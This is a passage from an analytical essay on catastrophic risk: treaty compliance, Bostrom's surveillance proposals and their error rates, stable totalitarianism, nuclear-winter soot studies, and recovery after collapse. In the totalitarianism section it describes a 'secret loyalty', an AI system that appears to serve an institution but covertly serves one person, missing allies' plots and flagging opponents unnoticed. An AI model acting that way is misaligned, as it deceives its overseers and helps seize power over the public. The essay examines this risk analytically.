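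The treaty's later extension to another group of chemicals helps to test these explanations. Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In the Kigali Amendment of 2016, members agreed to cut the use of HFCs by about 80 per cent by 2047, and the 2022 assessment estimated that this would avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. Production and consumption peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), and almost all members met their first targets. The harm from HFCs is as gradual and hard to see as the harm from carbon dioxide. But HFCs, like CFCs, come from specialised factories and have affordable substitutes, so these conditions probably matter most.

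If so, carbon may become easier to control as clean energy gets cheaper. The International Renewable Energy Agency estimates that the cost of electricity from new solar plants fell by about 90 per cent between 2010 and 2023. Over the past decade emissions fell in 63 countries, though they rose in 124. Lower costs would help against Type-2b dangers in general, because people don't need a treaty to give up a harmful product once a harmless one is cheaper.

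### When one defector is enough

The ozone treaty could tolerate cheating because the harm is the sum of many small contributions, so 99 per cent compliance prevents almost all of it. At its worst, the unexplained CFC-11 came to little more than 1 per cent of what the world had once produced each year. It slowed the ozone layer's recovery slightly, and governments had time to find the source and stop it.

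The same level of compliance would be disastrous if a single violation could devastate civilisation. If each of 197 countries had a 99 per cent chance of preventing every violation on its territory in a given year, the chance of no violations anywhere would be only about 14 per cent. Six years would also be far too long to take to discover that someone was making a contagious pathogen. Treaties on weapons face a milder version of this problem, because one government's secret arsenal can endanger all the others.

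*Why Cooperate?* (Barrett, 2007) distinguishes problems where the total effort matters, such as protecting the ozone layer, from those where the outcome depends on whoever does least. Eradicating smallpox was of the second kind, since one country with an uncontrolled outbreak could have reinfected the rest. Its success shows that countries can cooperate even when one country's failure could undo the work of the others. But every government wanted to be rid of smallpox, and those that lacked the means to vaccinate needed only money and help. Neither aid nor a ban on trade would stop someone who wanted to start an epidemic or bring down civilisation.

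## Proposals for universal surveillance and a world authority

Anyone who wants to start an epidemic has to prepare, which gives the police a chance to intervene first. Bostrom's general remedy combines policing that stops almost every such attempt with a global authority that can make every state do the policing. He claims only that the vulnerable world hypothesis gives a reason to create these powers, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true.

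*Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses Bostrom of offering a cure for everything. A commenter correctly replies that Bostrom himself discusses the dangers of surveillance and world government.

### Why policing needs a global authority

If one person could kill billions, any country that refused to monitor its people, perhaps because its constitution protects their privacy, would endanger all the others. Plotters from elsewhere could also move there. Bostrom compares such a country, even if it is otherwise well governed, to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists.

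Stronger government control over citizens could even make wars between states worse, since the bloodiest wars depended on governments' power to tax, conscript and persuade their people. A global authority could order every state to dismantle its nuclear weapons. It could then send inspectors to check, or keep its own arsenal in case any state rebuilt its weapons. Bostrom calls this solution trivial, but it is trivial only if the authority already has the power to enforce its orders.

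The authority could settle only the disputes that might devastate civilisation and leave everything else to states, so it would not have to be a full world government. Bostrom adds that, in theory, a single superpower would be enough if it were strong enough to impose a plan on everyone else in an emergency.

### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom illustrates the policing with a system he calls the High-tech Panopticon. The name comes from Jeremy Bentham's eighteenth-century prison design, in which inmates could never tell whether a guard was watching them.

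Everyone would wear a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag would send encrypted video and sound to computers, where AI would work out what the wearer was doing from hand movements, nearby objects and other clues. If something looked suspicious, a "freedom officer" would review the recording and could ask the wearer to explain, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People could take the tag off only where other sensors could watch them, including most indoor spaces and vehicles.

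The system includes some privacy protections. Software blurs intimate parts of the body and can hide faces and names until an investigation needs them. AI and people monitor the officers for abuse. In one variant, 100 randomly chosen citizens see anonymised footage, and the authorities learn whom it shows only if at least ten of the citizens want an investigation. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names as a reminder of the other ways a government might use such a system.

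Bostrom wrote in 2019 that watching everyone would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year. For eight billion people, that would be $1.12 trillion a year, or about 0.9 per cent of the $126.3 trillion that the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) projects for world output this year at market exchange rates. In 2019, world output was $88.5 trillion, and the same spending per person would have taken about 1.2 per cent. His claim was true then only if output was adjusted for lower prices in poorer countries.

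The $140 per person per year is an assumption, not an estimate of what the system would cost. Wages alone could use it up. If each officer cost as much as the world produces per person, about $15,800 a year, employing one officer for every 113 people would take the whole budget and leave nothing for the tags. One officer per 1,000 people would cost $16 per person and leave $124 for everything else. In the poorest countries, where people earn a few hundred dollars a year on average, $140 would be hard to afford, so richer countries would have to pay much of it. Bostrom thinks the system could still save money overall, because it might nearly eliminate many crimes and reduce the need for courts and prisons.

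### What small error rates mean for eight billion people

Such a system's effectiveness would depend on how long an attack took to prepare and whether the preparations were visible and looked different from ordinary activity. Bostrom thinks a state could plausibly already stop many kinds of Type-1 attack by making full use of existing technology. Biology would be among the harder cases, for the same reason that the Biological Weapons Convention is hard to verify.

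Suppose 8,000 of the world's eight billion people are plotting mass murder, and a universal surveillance system catches 99.9 per cent of them and wrongly flags one innocent person in 10,000. It would miss 8 plotters and flag 800,000 innocent people.

Civilisation could survive eight missed plotters if each could destroy only one city. At three million deaths per city, they would kill 24 million people, which is horrifying but only 2 per cent of the devastation threshold. Eight misses would be intolerable if each plotter could start a pandemic that killed billions. Even if each had only a 5 per cent chance of success, there would be a 34 per cent chance that at least one succeeded. If eight slipped through every decade, civilisation's chance of lasting a century would be under 2 per cent. To have a 95 per cent chance of missing nobody, the surveillance system would need to catch 99.9994 per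 cent of plotters.

One miss might also lead to others, because a plotter who found a blind spot could tell other plotters. Some plotters might work for the system. With one officer per 1,000 people, there would be eight million officers, and about eight of them would be plotters if plotters were as common among officers as among everyone else.

The people flagged would include 100 innocent people for every real plotter. Bostrom expects that after attackers had destroyed a few great cities, a frightened public would strongly support locking up everyone flagged, but he does not claim the public would be right.

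The harm done to innocent people would depend on what happened after they were flagged. Reviewing 800,000 flags a year for ten minutes each would take only about 75 full-time officers, but ten minutes of video would seldom reveal what a biologist intended. A longer second check could clear most innocent people, but it would also clear some plotters. If it cleared 99 per cent of the innocent people flagged and 1 per cent of the plotters, 8,000 innocent people would remain under suspicion and the number of plotters at large would rise from 8 to 88.

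Keeping false alarms down to 800,000 a year would be extremely difficult. A system that judged each person once a minute for 16 hours a day would make about 2.8 quadrillion judgements a year, so no more than one in 3.5 billion could be a false alarm.

### Building the system before anyone needs it

Bostrom doubts that governments would have time to take such drastic steps after a black ball appears. A leading laboratory might publish a result, and a week later a blogger might explain how anyone could use it for mass destruction. States would then have perhaps hours or days to respond, but a reliable surveillance system would take many years to build. Agreement between states can take even longer. During the Cold War, both superpowers accepted that they might be annihilated, yet decades of effort brought only limited disarmament.

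He therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving most of it switched off. This would create what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism", since a later government would only have to switch the system on. He quotes a warning by the writer Julian Sanchez about cameras in homes that the police could activate only with a warrant. The police might respect the law for many years, but the cameras would still be there if someone worse came to power.

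Bostrom replies that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a more dangerous one begun in a crisis. Suppose that a system built calmly has a 5 per cent chance of leading to tyranny, and one built in a panic has a 30 per cent chance. Building early is then safer if the chance of a panic is more than one in six. But this holds only if the early system's safeguards would survive the panic, and a frightened government might switch the system on and remove them.

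### How a tyranny could become permanent

Most totalitarian states have survived for only a few decades, according to *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2005), points out that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and that Deng Xiaoping let Chinese people resume fairly normal lives after Mao's death.

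In his chapter "The Totalitarian Threat", Caplan argues that a change of leader endangers totalitarian regimes because the successor may not share the founder's convictions. The existence of freer and richer countries also endangers them, because officials and citizens can see that they could live differently. A world government would remove that comparison, and technology could make a change of leader less risky for the regime.

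Better surveillance could help a regime last much longer. If each new ruler had a 30 per cent chance of loosening control, a regime would have less than a 3 per cent chance of surviving ten changes of ruler. If better surveillance cut each ruler's chance of loosening control to 1 per cent, the regime would have a 60 per cent chance of surviving 50 changes, which would take 1,000 years if they came 20 years apart.

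*Risks of stable totalitarianism*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes two hurdles for a regime seeking lasting tyranny: dominating a large part of the world, and then eliminating outside competition, internal resistance and political change. A world authority with universal surveillance would already have cleared the first hurdle and made the second easier to clear before any tyrant took it over.

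AI may already help governments control dissent. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja and colleagues found that local unrest in China led officials to buy more facial-recognition technology, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. The study is good evidence about protests in one country, but it cannot show whether a regime could last for centuries.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers how a small group might use AI to seize power. One danger is a secret loyalty, where an AI system appears to serve an institution but really serves one person. In the Panopticon, such a system could overlook plots by that person's allies and flag opponents, without the officers noticing anything unusual.

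Caplan recalls on Econlib (2008) that he estimated a 5 per cent chance of a world totalitarian government emerging within 1,000 years and then lasting for at least another 1,000. Spread evenly, that is about 0.5 per cent per century. He admits that the figure involved guesswork and says he has never lost sleep over it. He finds it particularly frightening that exaggerated fears of doomsday might persuade people to accept a world government.

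### Mistakes without rivals to expose them

A world authority could do lasting harm without being cruel. In 1948 the Soviet Union suppressed genetics in favour of Trofim Lysenko's false theories of heredity. Biologists elsewhere carried on and discovered the structure of DNA five years later, and the contrast made Lysenko's position harder to defend. An authority that controlled research everywhere could have stopped genetics altogether. Bostrom acknowledges this danger and calls such a world order a single point of failure.

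Bostrom wants the policing to suppress only acts that an overwhelming majority opposes. But majorities change their minds, partly because some people break the rules. Sex between men was a crime in England until 1967, and if the police had caught every offender, far fewer gay men would have been free to campaign against the law. As Bostrom acknowledges, people who believe everything they do is recorded may also avoid saying anything unpopular.

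The authority would also have to decide which research to forbid, often on thin evidence. Cremer and Kemp want more democratic judgement and a wider range of assumptions in the study of existential risk. The case for both is even stronger when a mistaken judgement would bind the whole world and nobody could try an alternative.

### Who would rule

People argued about a world state long before the technologies that now prompt the debate existed. Immanuel Kant feared in 1795 that a universal monarchy would become a soulless despotism and then collapse into anarchy. The political scientist Alexander Wendt is more optimistic. In *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003), he argued that people's struggle for recognition, together with increasingly destructive war, would produce a world state within perhaps 100 to 200 years. That may be far too late if a black ball appears this century.

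No great power is proposing a world state today. Democracies would hesitate to put their citizens under an authority that autocratic governments might control. V-Dem, a Swedish institute that measures democracy, estimated that 72 per cent of the world's people lived under autocracies in 2024, and if everyone had one vote, China and India together would have about 35 per cent of the votes. Autocrats would refuse to join an authority that might make them hold free elections.

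If states cannot agree on an authority, one of them could try to impose its own. Its rivals would then have the same reason to attack as they would in a race for superintelligence, so trying to end one Type-2a danger might create another. The great powers could not agree in 1946 on whether disarmament or controls should come first, even though only one country had the bomb.

Even a successful world authority could face civil wars, possibly over control of its nuclear arsenal. It might also suppress inventions that threatened its power and develop new weapons to protect that power.

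### Comparing the risk removed with the risk added

The argument depends on whether universal surveillance and a world authority would remove more risk than they add. Suppose that civilisation has a 10 per cent chance of devastation this century, and that these measures would cut that risk by 80 per cent, or 8 percentage points. If they also added a 3-point risk of lasting tyranny and a 2-point risk of an equally devastating war over who should rule, the total risk would still fall by 3 points.

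The result changes for someone who cares mainly about permanent losses. If people eventually recovered from three-quarters of such devastations and wars, the new powers would reduce the risk of permanent loss by only 2 points and add 3.5 points, 3 of them from tyranny. If half of the tyrannies also eventually fell, the risks removed and added would be equal.

Nobody knows the real numbers. The first depends on inventions that nobody has made, and no state has ever ruled the world or watched everyone continuously. Every totalitarian state so far has had rivals, so these states are a poor guide to a world state, which would have none. Caplan's 5 per cent doesn't settle the matter, because it covers every route to world tyranny, not just the risk that this one would add. The case for universal surveillance is strongest if there is a substantial chance of a danger that narrower measures could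 not handle.

### Revealing one fact at a time

Surveillance might be safer if it revealed less. A sniffer dog can indicate that a bag contains explosives, while an officer who opened the bag would see everything in it. Researchers use the term structured transparency for systems that let someone check a particular fact without learning the rest.

Bostrom suggests that several independent bodies should have to give permission before a surveillance system can operate, and that officials should see only what they need. Cryptography could enforce part of this. Engineers might divide the key to all recordings among five bodies so that any three together could unlock a recording. If each body had an independent 10 per cent chance of being corrupt, the chance of at least three being corrupt would be just under 1 per cent. Requiring all five would reduce the risk to one in 100,000, but any one body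 could then block an urgent investigation.

These figures are reassuring only if the bodies are independent. A ruler who appointed the heads of all five would have the whole key. Cryptography also cannot protect people from a government that owns the cameras and replaces the software.

In *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020), Andrew Trask and colleagues point out that people who rely on an answer also need to know that the original data were genuine. A perfect analysis of a tag's video would be useless if a plotter had fed the camera a false picture.

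Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, hopes that structured transparency can provide security without dystopia. An AI inspector might examine a secret laboratory, report only whether the laboratory was following an agreed rule, and keep no other record. A government that would never admit a foreign official might accept this. It would need to be sure that the AI had no secret loyalty, and its rivals would need to know that the forbidden work was not happening elsewhere.

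Nielsen sets a more ambitious goal of "provably beneficial surveillance", which would guarantee liberties at least as good as today's while detecting and suppressing catastrophic risks. By "provably" he means very strong guarantees, with mathematical proofs where possible and practical safeguards elsewhere. He is encouraged that most existing surveillance systems have had little outside oversight or competition, because this leaves many obvious improvements untried.

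Nielsen is also surprised by how little harm Apple, Google, Microsoft and the US National Security Agency seem to have done with all they know. He thinks Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about the typical citizen. But Apple cannot arrest anyone, and its customers can leave. Courts and elections also restrain these organisations, but a tyrant could abolish both. Nielsen has not yet designed such a system, so it is too early to judge whether one could work.

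### Watching a few materials and services

Narrower controls would avoid most of these problems. Bostrom suggests starting with measures such as tracking important biological equipment, checking the backgrounds of staff in certain laboratories and protecting whistleblowers. A few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, which would be easier to control than having a synthesiser in every laboratory. He also mentions requiring tags only for people of particular concern, or keeping people under only weak suspicion away from dangerous equipment without imprisoning them.

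False alarms are easier to handle when surveillance covers a small group, as with screening laboratory specialists. If a million people had access to such equipment and only they were monitored, the Panopticon's error rate would produce about 100 false alarms. Each person flagged could have a proper hearing, and people without access would keep their privacy.

Drexler proposed an early control of this kind in *Engines of Creation* (1986), a tiny sealed laboratory in which anyone could experiment with self-replicating machines. Only information could leave, and tampering would destroy the contents. The laboratory would stop a dangerous machine from getting out, but not the instructions for making one, so it would be little help if the instructions were all an attacker needed.

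Narrow controls work only while a dangerous ability depends on materials, equipment or services that governments can watch. Screening DNA orders, for instance, would achieve much less if people could easily make DNA at home. Bostrom warns that the protection might be temporary, and that once it failed it would be too late to build broader controls.

That is a good reason to develop and test structured transparency now, since governments can support the research without monitoring anyone. It is a much weaker reason to install universal surveillance before anyone has identified a danger that requires it. Governments can repeal a laboratory licensing rule that proves unnecessary, but citizens might never be able to dismantle a worldwide surveillance system.

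## Nuclear winter and whether civilisation could recover from collapse

No treaty, defence or police force can rule out catastrophe, and the future after one would depend on how many people survived and what they could rebuild. Nuclear war is a good case because scientists have studied its aftermath for more than 40 years. CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), the notice of a lecture by the atmospheric scientist Brian Toon, puts possible deaths from the explosions in the hundreds of millions. Environmental change and social breakdown could kill ten times as many, though that number is much harder to predict.

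### How smoke could cause a famine

A nuclear explosion over a city starts many fires. With enough fuel and little wind, they can merge into a firestorm, a huge fire whose rising column of hot air carries soot upwards. Rain soon washes soot out of the lower atmosphere, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, above the weather, can stay for years because sunlight warms the dark particles and the air around them rises. Less sunlight then reaches the ground, so the land cools, rainfall declines and harvests fail. Scientists call the most severe form of this cooling nuclear winter.

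Smoke from forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019–20 rose into the stratosphere in this way and stayed there for months. Those fires are evidence for the mechanism, but they don't show how large the effects of a war would be, because they produced at most 0.02 million tonnes of soot, 1/250 of the smallest amount in the main famine study. Smoke from a nuclear war would also damage the ozone layer, letting more ultraviolet light reach the ground. According to *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026), the health effects could last a century, because the extra exposure permanently raises a person's risk of skin cancer.

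In the main famine study, Lili Xia and colleagues (2022) used linked models of the climate, crops and fisheries to estimate the effects of six amounts of soot. The first five wars in the table are between India and Pakistan. The last involves attacks on the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, Germany and Japan.

| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons used on cities | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
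|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The main crops supply 7 per cent fewer calories over the first five years with 5 million tonnes of soot, and about 90 per cent fewer in the third and fourth years with 150 million tonnes. *Nuclear winter responses to nuclear war between the United States and Russia* (Coupe, Bardeen and colleagues, 2019) found that 150 million tonnes cooled the world by more than 8°C on average in two climate models. For comparison, the world was about 5°C cooler than now in the last ice age.

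Xia and colleagues used the 2010 population of 6.7 billion, so 15 per cent is about one billion people. In the third row and every row below it, famine alone crosses the devastation threshold.

These figures assume that countries stop trading food, that people eat all stored food in the first year, and that half the grain now fed to animals goes to people. They also assume that each country feeds as many people as it can and gives the rest nothing. The same method implies that ending food trade in 2010 would have left about 5 per cent of people, or 350 million, without enough food even with normal harvests. That is more than the 255 million in the smallest war, where people eat some of the animals' grain, so lost trade probably accounts for much of the smaller figure.

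Xia and colleagues also calculated that, even with 47 million tonnes of soot, there would be enough food for everyone if people shared it equally across the world, wasted none of it and ate all the crops now fed to animals. The same war could therefore starve 2.5 billion people or almost nobody, depending on how governments responded. Frightened governments would probably do much worse than the best case. With 150 million tonnes, the food supply would fall by more than three-quarters, which is too little to feed everyone however it was shared.

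### The dispute over soot

Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, simulated the smallest of these wars in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018). The simulated fires produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, but nearly all of it stayed below 12 kilometres, where rain could remove it. None of their simulations produced a nuclear winter. When they placed 5 million tonnes of soot high in the atmosphere from the start, their climate model gave results similar to those of earlier studies. The two sides therefore agree fairly well about the effects of soot in the stratosphere, but disagree about how much would get there.

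Alan Robock, one of Xia's co-authors, and others objected that the Los Alamos team had assumed too little fuel and ignored the heat that water vapour releases as it condenses in rising smoke. In *Reply to Comment by Robock et al*, the team reported further simulations with different amounts of fuel and agreed that moisture needed more study. They accepted that no firestorm had formed in their simulation but argued that one was unlikely in a modern concrete city.

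The objection about moisture is a good one, because a dry simulation is a poor guide to what a firestorm would do. In *Latent Heating Is Required for Firestorm Plumes to Reach the Stratosphere*, Tarshish and Romps (2022) calculated that a dry column of smoke would have to be at least 60°C warmer than the surrounding air at the top of the atmosphere's lowest layer to reach the stratosphere above it. Their simulated dry columns were at most about half that much warmer, while moist ones could reach the stratosphere.

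Whether a firestorm would form depends on how much there is to burn. *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (Wagman et al., 2020) found that fires consuming 10 kilograms of fuel per square metre had no effect on the average global climate. With 160 kilograms per square metre and 100 simultaneous fires like the great urban firestorms of the past, soot reached the stratosphere and cooled the ground. The soot affected sunlight for about four years, compared with 8 to 15 in earlier studies. *COMBUST* (2025) maps the combustible material in American buildings, so it doesn't help estimate how Indian or Pakistani cities would burn. The atomic bombing of Hiroshima caused a firestorm, but the bombing of Nagasaki did not.

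Many studies assume an amount of soot instead of estimating it. Piacente (2026), in *Un conflicto nuclear en la frontera entre Ucrania y Rusia*, describes one that starts with 5 million tonnes in the stratosphere. In that study, the northern hemisphere cools by about 1°C in the first year and the climate remains disturbed for about six years. This is useful for planning, but it isn't evidence that a war would put that much soot in the stratosphere.

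The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) is an independent review requested by Congress. The committee found the greatest uncertainty in how cities burn and how people respond, and recommended that different groups run their models on the same scenarios. It also thought a country would more plausibly use about half its arsenal than all of it. The committee did no modelling of its own and gave no estimate of cooling or deaths.

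The committee's largest baseline scenario has 2,000 warheads, less than half the number in the largest war Xia modelled. At the same amount of soot per weapon, they would produce about 68 million tonnes, more than any of the India–Pakistan wars in the table. They would produce less if many hit missile silos instead of cities.

Ross (2025) notes in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that scientists at the weapons laboratories have generally doubted nuclear winter, while those at universities have generally supported it. He attributes the laboratories' doubt to their interest in keeping nuclear war thinkable. That interest is a reason to check their work, but it does not show that the work is wrong. The division is also less clear than he suggests, because Wagman's team worked at Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory, and found that soot could reach the stratosphere. A United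 Nations panel expects to report in 2027.

### Feeding people with little sunlight

Stored grain would help at first. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization has recently put world stocks at around 900 million tonnes. A person needs about 225 kilograms of grain a year to get 2,100 calories a day from grain alone, so eight billion people would need 1.8 billion tonnes. The stocks would last about six months if nobody fed any to animals and every country shared, but a large part of the grain is in China.

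A year's reserve of grain would take 60 per cent of one world harvest. At $250 a tonne, it would cost $450 billion, excluding storage, and buying so much at once would push the price up for the poor. Five years' supply would take three harvests. Stockpiles are therefore a way to gain time to produce food by other means.

In *Feeding Everyone No Matter What* (2014), David Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce proposed foods that need little or no sunlight, such as mushrooms grown on wood, bacteria fed on natural gas, and sugar made from plant fibre. Seaweed needs light, but it grows fast and tolerates dim conditions. Jehn and colleagues (2024) modelled its growth in tropical seas after a nuclear war and estimated that farms could supply the equivalent of 45 per cent of human food demand within 9 to 14 months. Some of that would have to be used as animal feed or fuel, because seaweed contains too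 much iodine for people to live on it.

Rivers and colleagues (2024) concluded that combining such foods with rationing, hardier crops and continued trade could greatly reduce the famine, even with 150 million tonnes of soot. Like the seaweed estimate, this assumes that people could still make rope, run factories and ship the food. It shows what is physically possible, but a war that destroyed the largest industrial economies would make it much harder to achieve. Even on the faster schedule, seaweed farms would not be at full size until about three months after the grain ran out, so people would also need some harvests and strict rationing from the first week.

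Preparation costs much less than a large reserve. Governments could test the foods on a small scale, choose factories to convert and agree in advance to keep trading. The trade agreement might save more lives than any new food, but it would be the easiest commitment to break.

### What survivors would have to work with

Suppose all this fails and civilisation collapses. In a 2020 essay, Luisa Rodriguez considered catastrophes that killed 50, 90 and 99.99 per cent of humanity. Even the last would leave 800,000 people, and she thought they were unlikely to die out within a generation. Survivors would live in many places, and the fewer there were, the longer the remaining supplies would last. Xia's models suggest that Australia and New Zealand, which together have more than 30 million people, would suffer much less than most countries. They would still lose imported fuel, medicines and machine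 parts.

Survival doesn't guarantee recovery, but William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), and Haydn Belfield, in *Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk* (2023), think recovery is likely too. Farming would be easier for survivors than it was for the first farmers, because people have spent thousands of years breeding better crops. If 80 million people survived and got one tonne of grain from each hectare, a rough pre-industrial yield, they could feed themselves from less than 2 per cent of today's cropland. But many modern varieties do badly when farmers replant their own seed, so survivors would need older ones. The Svalbard seed vault in the Norwegian Arctic holds over a million samples.

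Libraries would preserve a great deal of knowledge. Blanco and colleagues also recommend "recovery kits", collections of the knowledge needed to rebuild industry. They point out that later generations might not know the kits existed or might be unable to interpret them. Readers might also lack practical skill, as Aum's biologists did.

The most serious doubt about recovery is whether survivors would have enough fuel. Britain mined very roughly 2 billion tonnes of coal between 1700 and 1850, while it industrialised, about three months of world production today. Plenty of coal remains underground, but people have already mined much of what simple tools can reach. MacAskill thinks burning the rest of the easily reached coal would make recovery harder, and counts this as a reason to leave it in the ground. Survivors could partly make up for scarce coal by using charcoal and water power, and by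 reusing metal from abandoned cities instead of smelting ore.

History provides little evidence about whether industry would return after a collapse. People invented farming independently in several parts of the world, but industrialisation began only once, after about 10,000 years of farming. Industrialising may be difficult, or it may have spread too quickly for anyone else to start it independently.

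### The Black Death and Hiroshima

The Black Death killed a share of Europe's people far above Bostrom's threshold in a few years, but European civilisation survived. Governments kept collecting taxes, England and France resumed their war, and wages rose because workers were scarce. The population took roughly two centuries to recover.

The Black Death left fields, animals, tools and buildings intact, and it did not dim the sun. Most survivors were farmers who could produce their own food, whereas a modern city dweller depends on power stations, lorries and strangers with special skills. The plague is therefore good evidence that institutions can survive huge loss of life, but much weaker evidence that they could survive losing the harvest and the power grid as well.

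Unlike medieval Europe, Hiroshima suffered physical destruction. The bomb had killed about 140,000 people by the end of 1945, yet some trams were running again within three days and the population returned to its pre-war size in about ten years. But Hiroshima was one city in a country that still had a government, farms and undamaged towns, and the war ended nine days later. After a large nuclear war, hundreds of cities might need help at once, with few places able to send it.

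### Fragile systems and unequal societies

David Manheim argues in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020) that civilisation could fail without any single destructive invention. As technology advances, people build more complex and interdependent systems. Competition rewards efficiency, so companies remove spare capacity that costs money every day and is useful only in a crisis. Manheim suggests that growing fragility may be inevitable, which would make the world vulnerable in Bostrom's sense even if no one ever invents a black-ball technology.

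Suppose a society needs ten systems, such as power, water and banking, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year. If one failure brings down the rest, the chance of a general breakdown is nearly 10 per cent a year. If each system has an independent backup that is just as reliable, the chance falls to about 0.1 per cent. Each company may still save money by dropping its backup, because the losses from a general breakdown fall mostly on others.

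The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* applies the same concern to a limited nuclear exchange, which could disrupt food, water and finance far from the explosions. But links between countries also protect people, including the 350 million who depend on traded food. In 2020 the pandemic disrupted almost every economy at once, yet world output fell by only about 3 per cent and recovered the next year. Manheim makes a strong case for backups, but nobody has shown that fragility must keep growing.

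Optimists about recovery list what survivors would still have. Manheim weakens their case by questioning how much of it would work without everything else. For example, an undamaged factory is useless if its parts come from 20 countries and can no longer be delivered.

In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), Luke Kemp studies several hundred societies over about 5,000 years. He argues that states built on domination become fragile as their elites take more wealth and compete for power, until a drought, invasion or epidemic brings them down. Many ordinary people were better off after these collapses because they escaped taxes and forced labour. Skeletons suggest, for example, that people grew taller after the fall of the western Roman Empire.

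Kemp expects a modern collapse to do more harm than earlier ones. Roman peasants could carry on farming when the state failed, but few people today could feed themselves, and no earlier collapse involved nuclear weapons. His history is evidence that a population can survive the collapse of its state. It is weaker evidence that inequality causes collapse, since nearly all large states were unequal, including those that lasted for centuries. If he is right about the cause, survivors who rebuilt the same kind of hierarchy would make their new society prone to collapse too.

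### Facing the same test again

A recovered civilisation would eventually face the dangers that destroyed the last one. If it has a 90 per cent chance of recovering from each collapse, the chance of recovering from ten in a row is 0.9 to the power of 10, or 35 per cent. For 44 in a row, it is below 1 per cent. As with a constant yearly hazard, a high chance of recovering each time is not enough for civilisation to last indefinitely.

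The second test could be harder than the first. Survivors would know that nuclear weapons are possible, which Szilard had to work out. They might also find highly enriched uranium in old storage sites, which could make the scarcity of fissile material much less of an obstacle. The world has about 1,200 tonnes of it, enough for more than 40,000 bombs by the IAEA's rough measure, and it will remain usable for far longer than any recovery would take.

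Blanco and colleagues simulated repeated collapse in more detail, but their results mainly reflect their assumptions. In seven of their ten futures, civilisation collapsed in all 200 runs. The only futures with no collapses were the two in which they had set both resource use and outside hazards to zero.

In an authoritarian future called "Big Brother is Watching", the model's civilisation starts with 400 units of resources and uses 1.2 a year, so it runs out after about 330 years even if nothing else goes wrong. After 40 years of inactivity it regains 60 units, enough for 50 years, and then collapses again. Technology has no effect on resources or danger in the model, so no invention can slow the decline. The equations also guarantee a recovery after every collapse, so they cannot help to estimate how likely recovery is. Blanco and colleagues acknowledge that their recovery values are "not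 based on empirical observation".

These calculations leave out the possibility that people might learn. Suppose that each recovered civilisation has a 20 per cent chance of finding a way to prevent any further collapse, and otherwise collapses again. If P is the chance, just after a collapse, that humanity will eventually reach safety, then

P = 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8P)

which gives 64 per cent. If the chance of learning is only 5 per cent each time, P is 31 per cent. If nobody ever learns, it is zero.

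People have sometimes learned from disasters. In 1377, about 30 years after the Black Death arrived, the Adriatic port of Ragusa began to isolate travellers from infected places, and other cities later copied it. Two world wars led governments to create the United Nations, but they did not agree on the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy, proposed a year after Hiroshima. In 2020, a century after the Spanish flu, the United States ran short of masks. These examples suggest that people act on a disaster when they remember it well and the remedy doesn't require them to trust a rival.

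Survivors of a collapse might take centuries to regain dangerous technology, and by then they could know the disaster only as a legend, from which they would not learn how to verify an arms treaty. After a quick recovery, people would remember the disaster more clearly but have less time to build better institutions before they could make the weapons again. Recovery kits could include a record of what went wrong as well as instructions for making steel, but someone would have to write that record before the collapse, when people still disagreed about which danger was the most serious.
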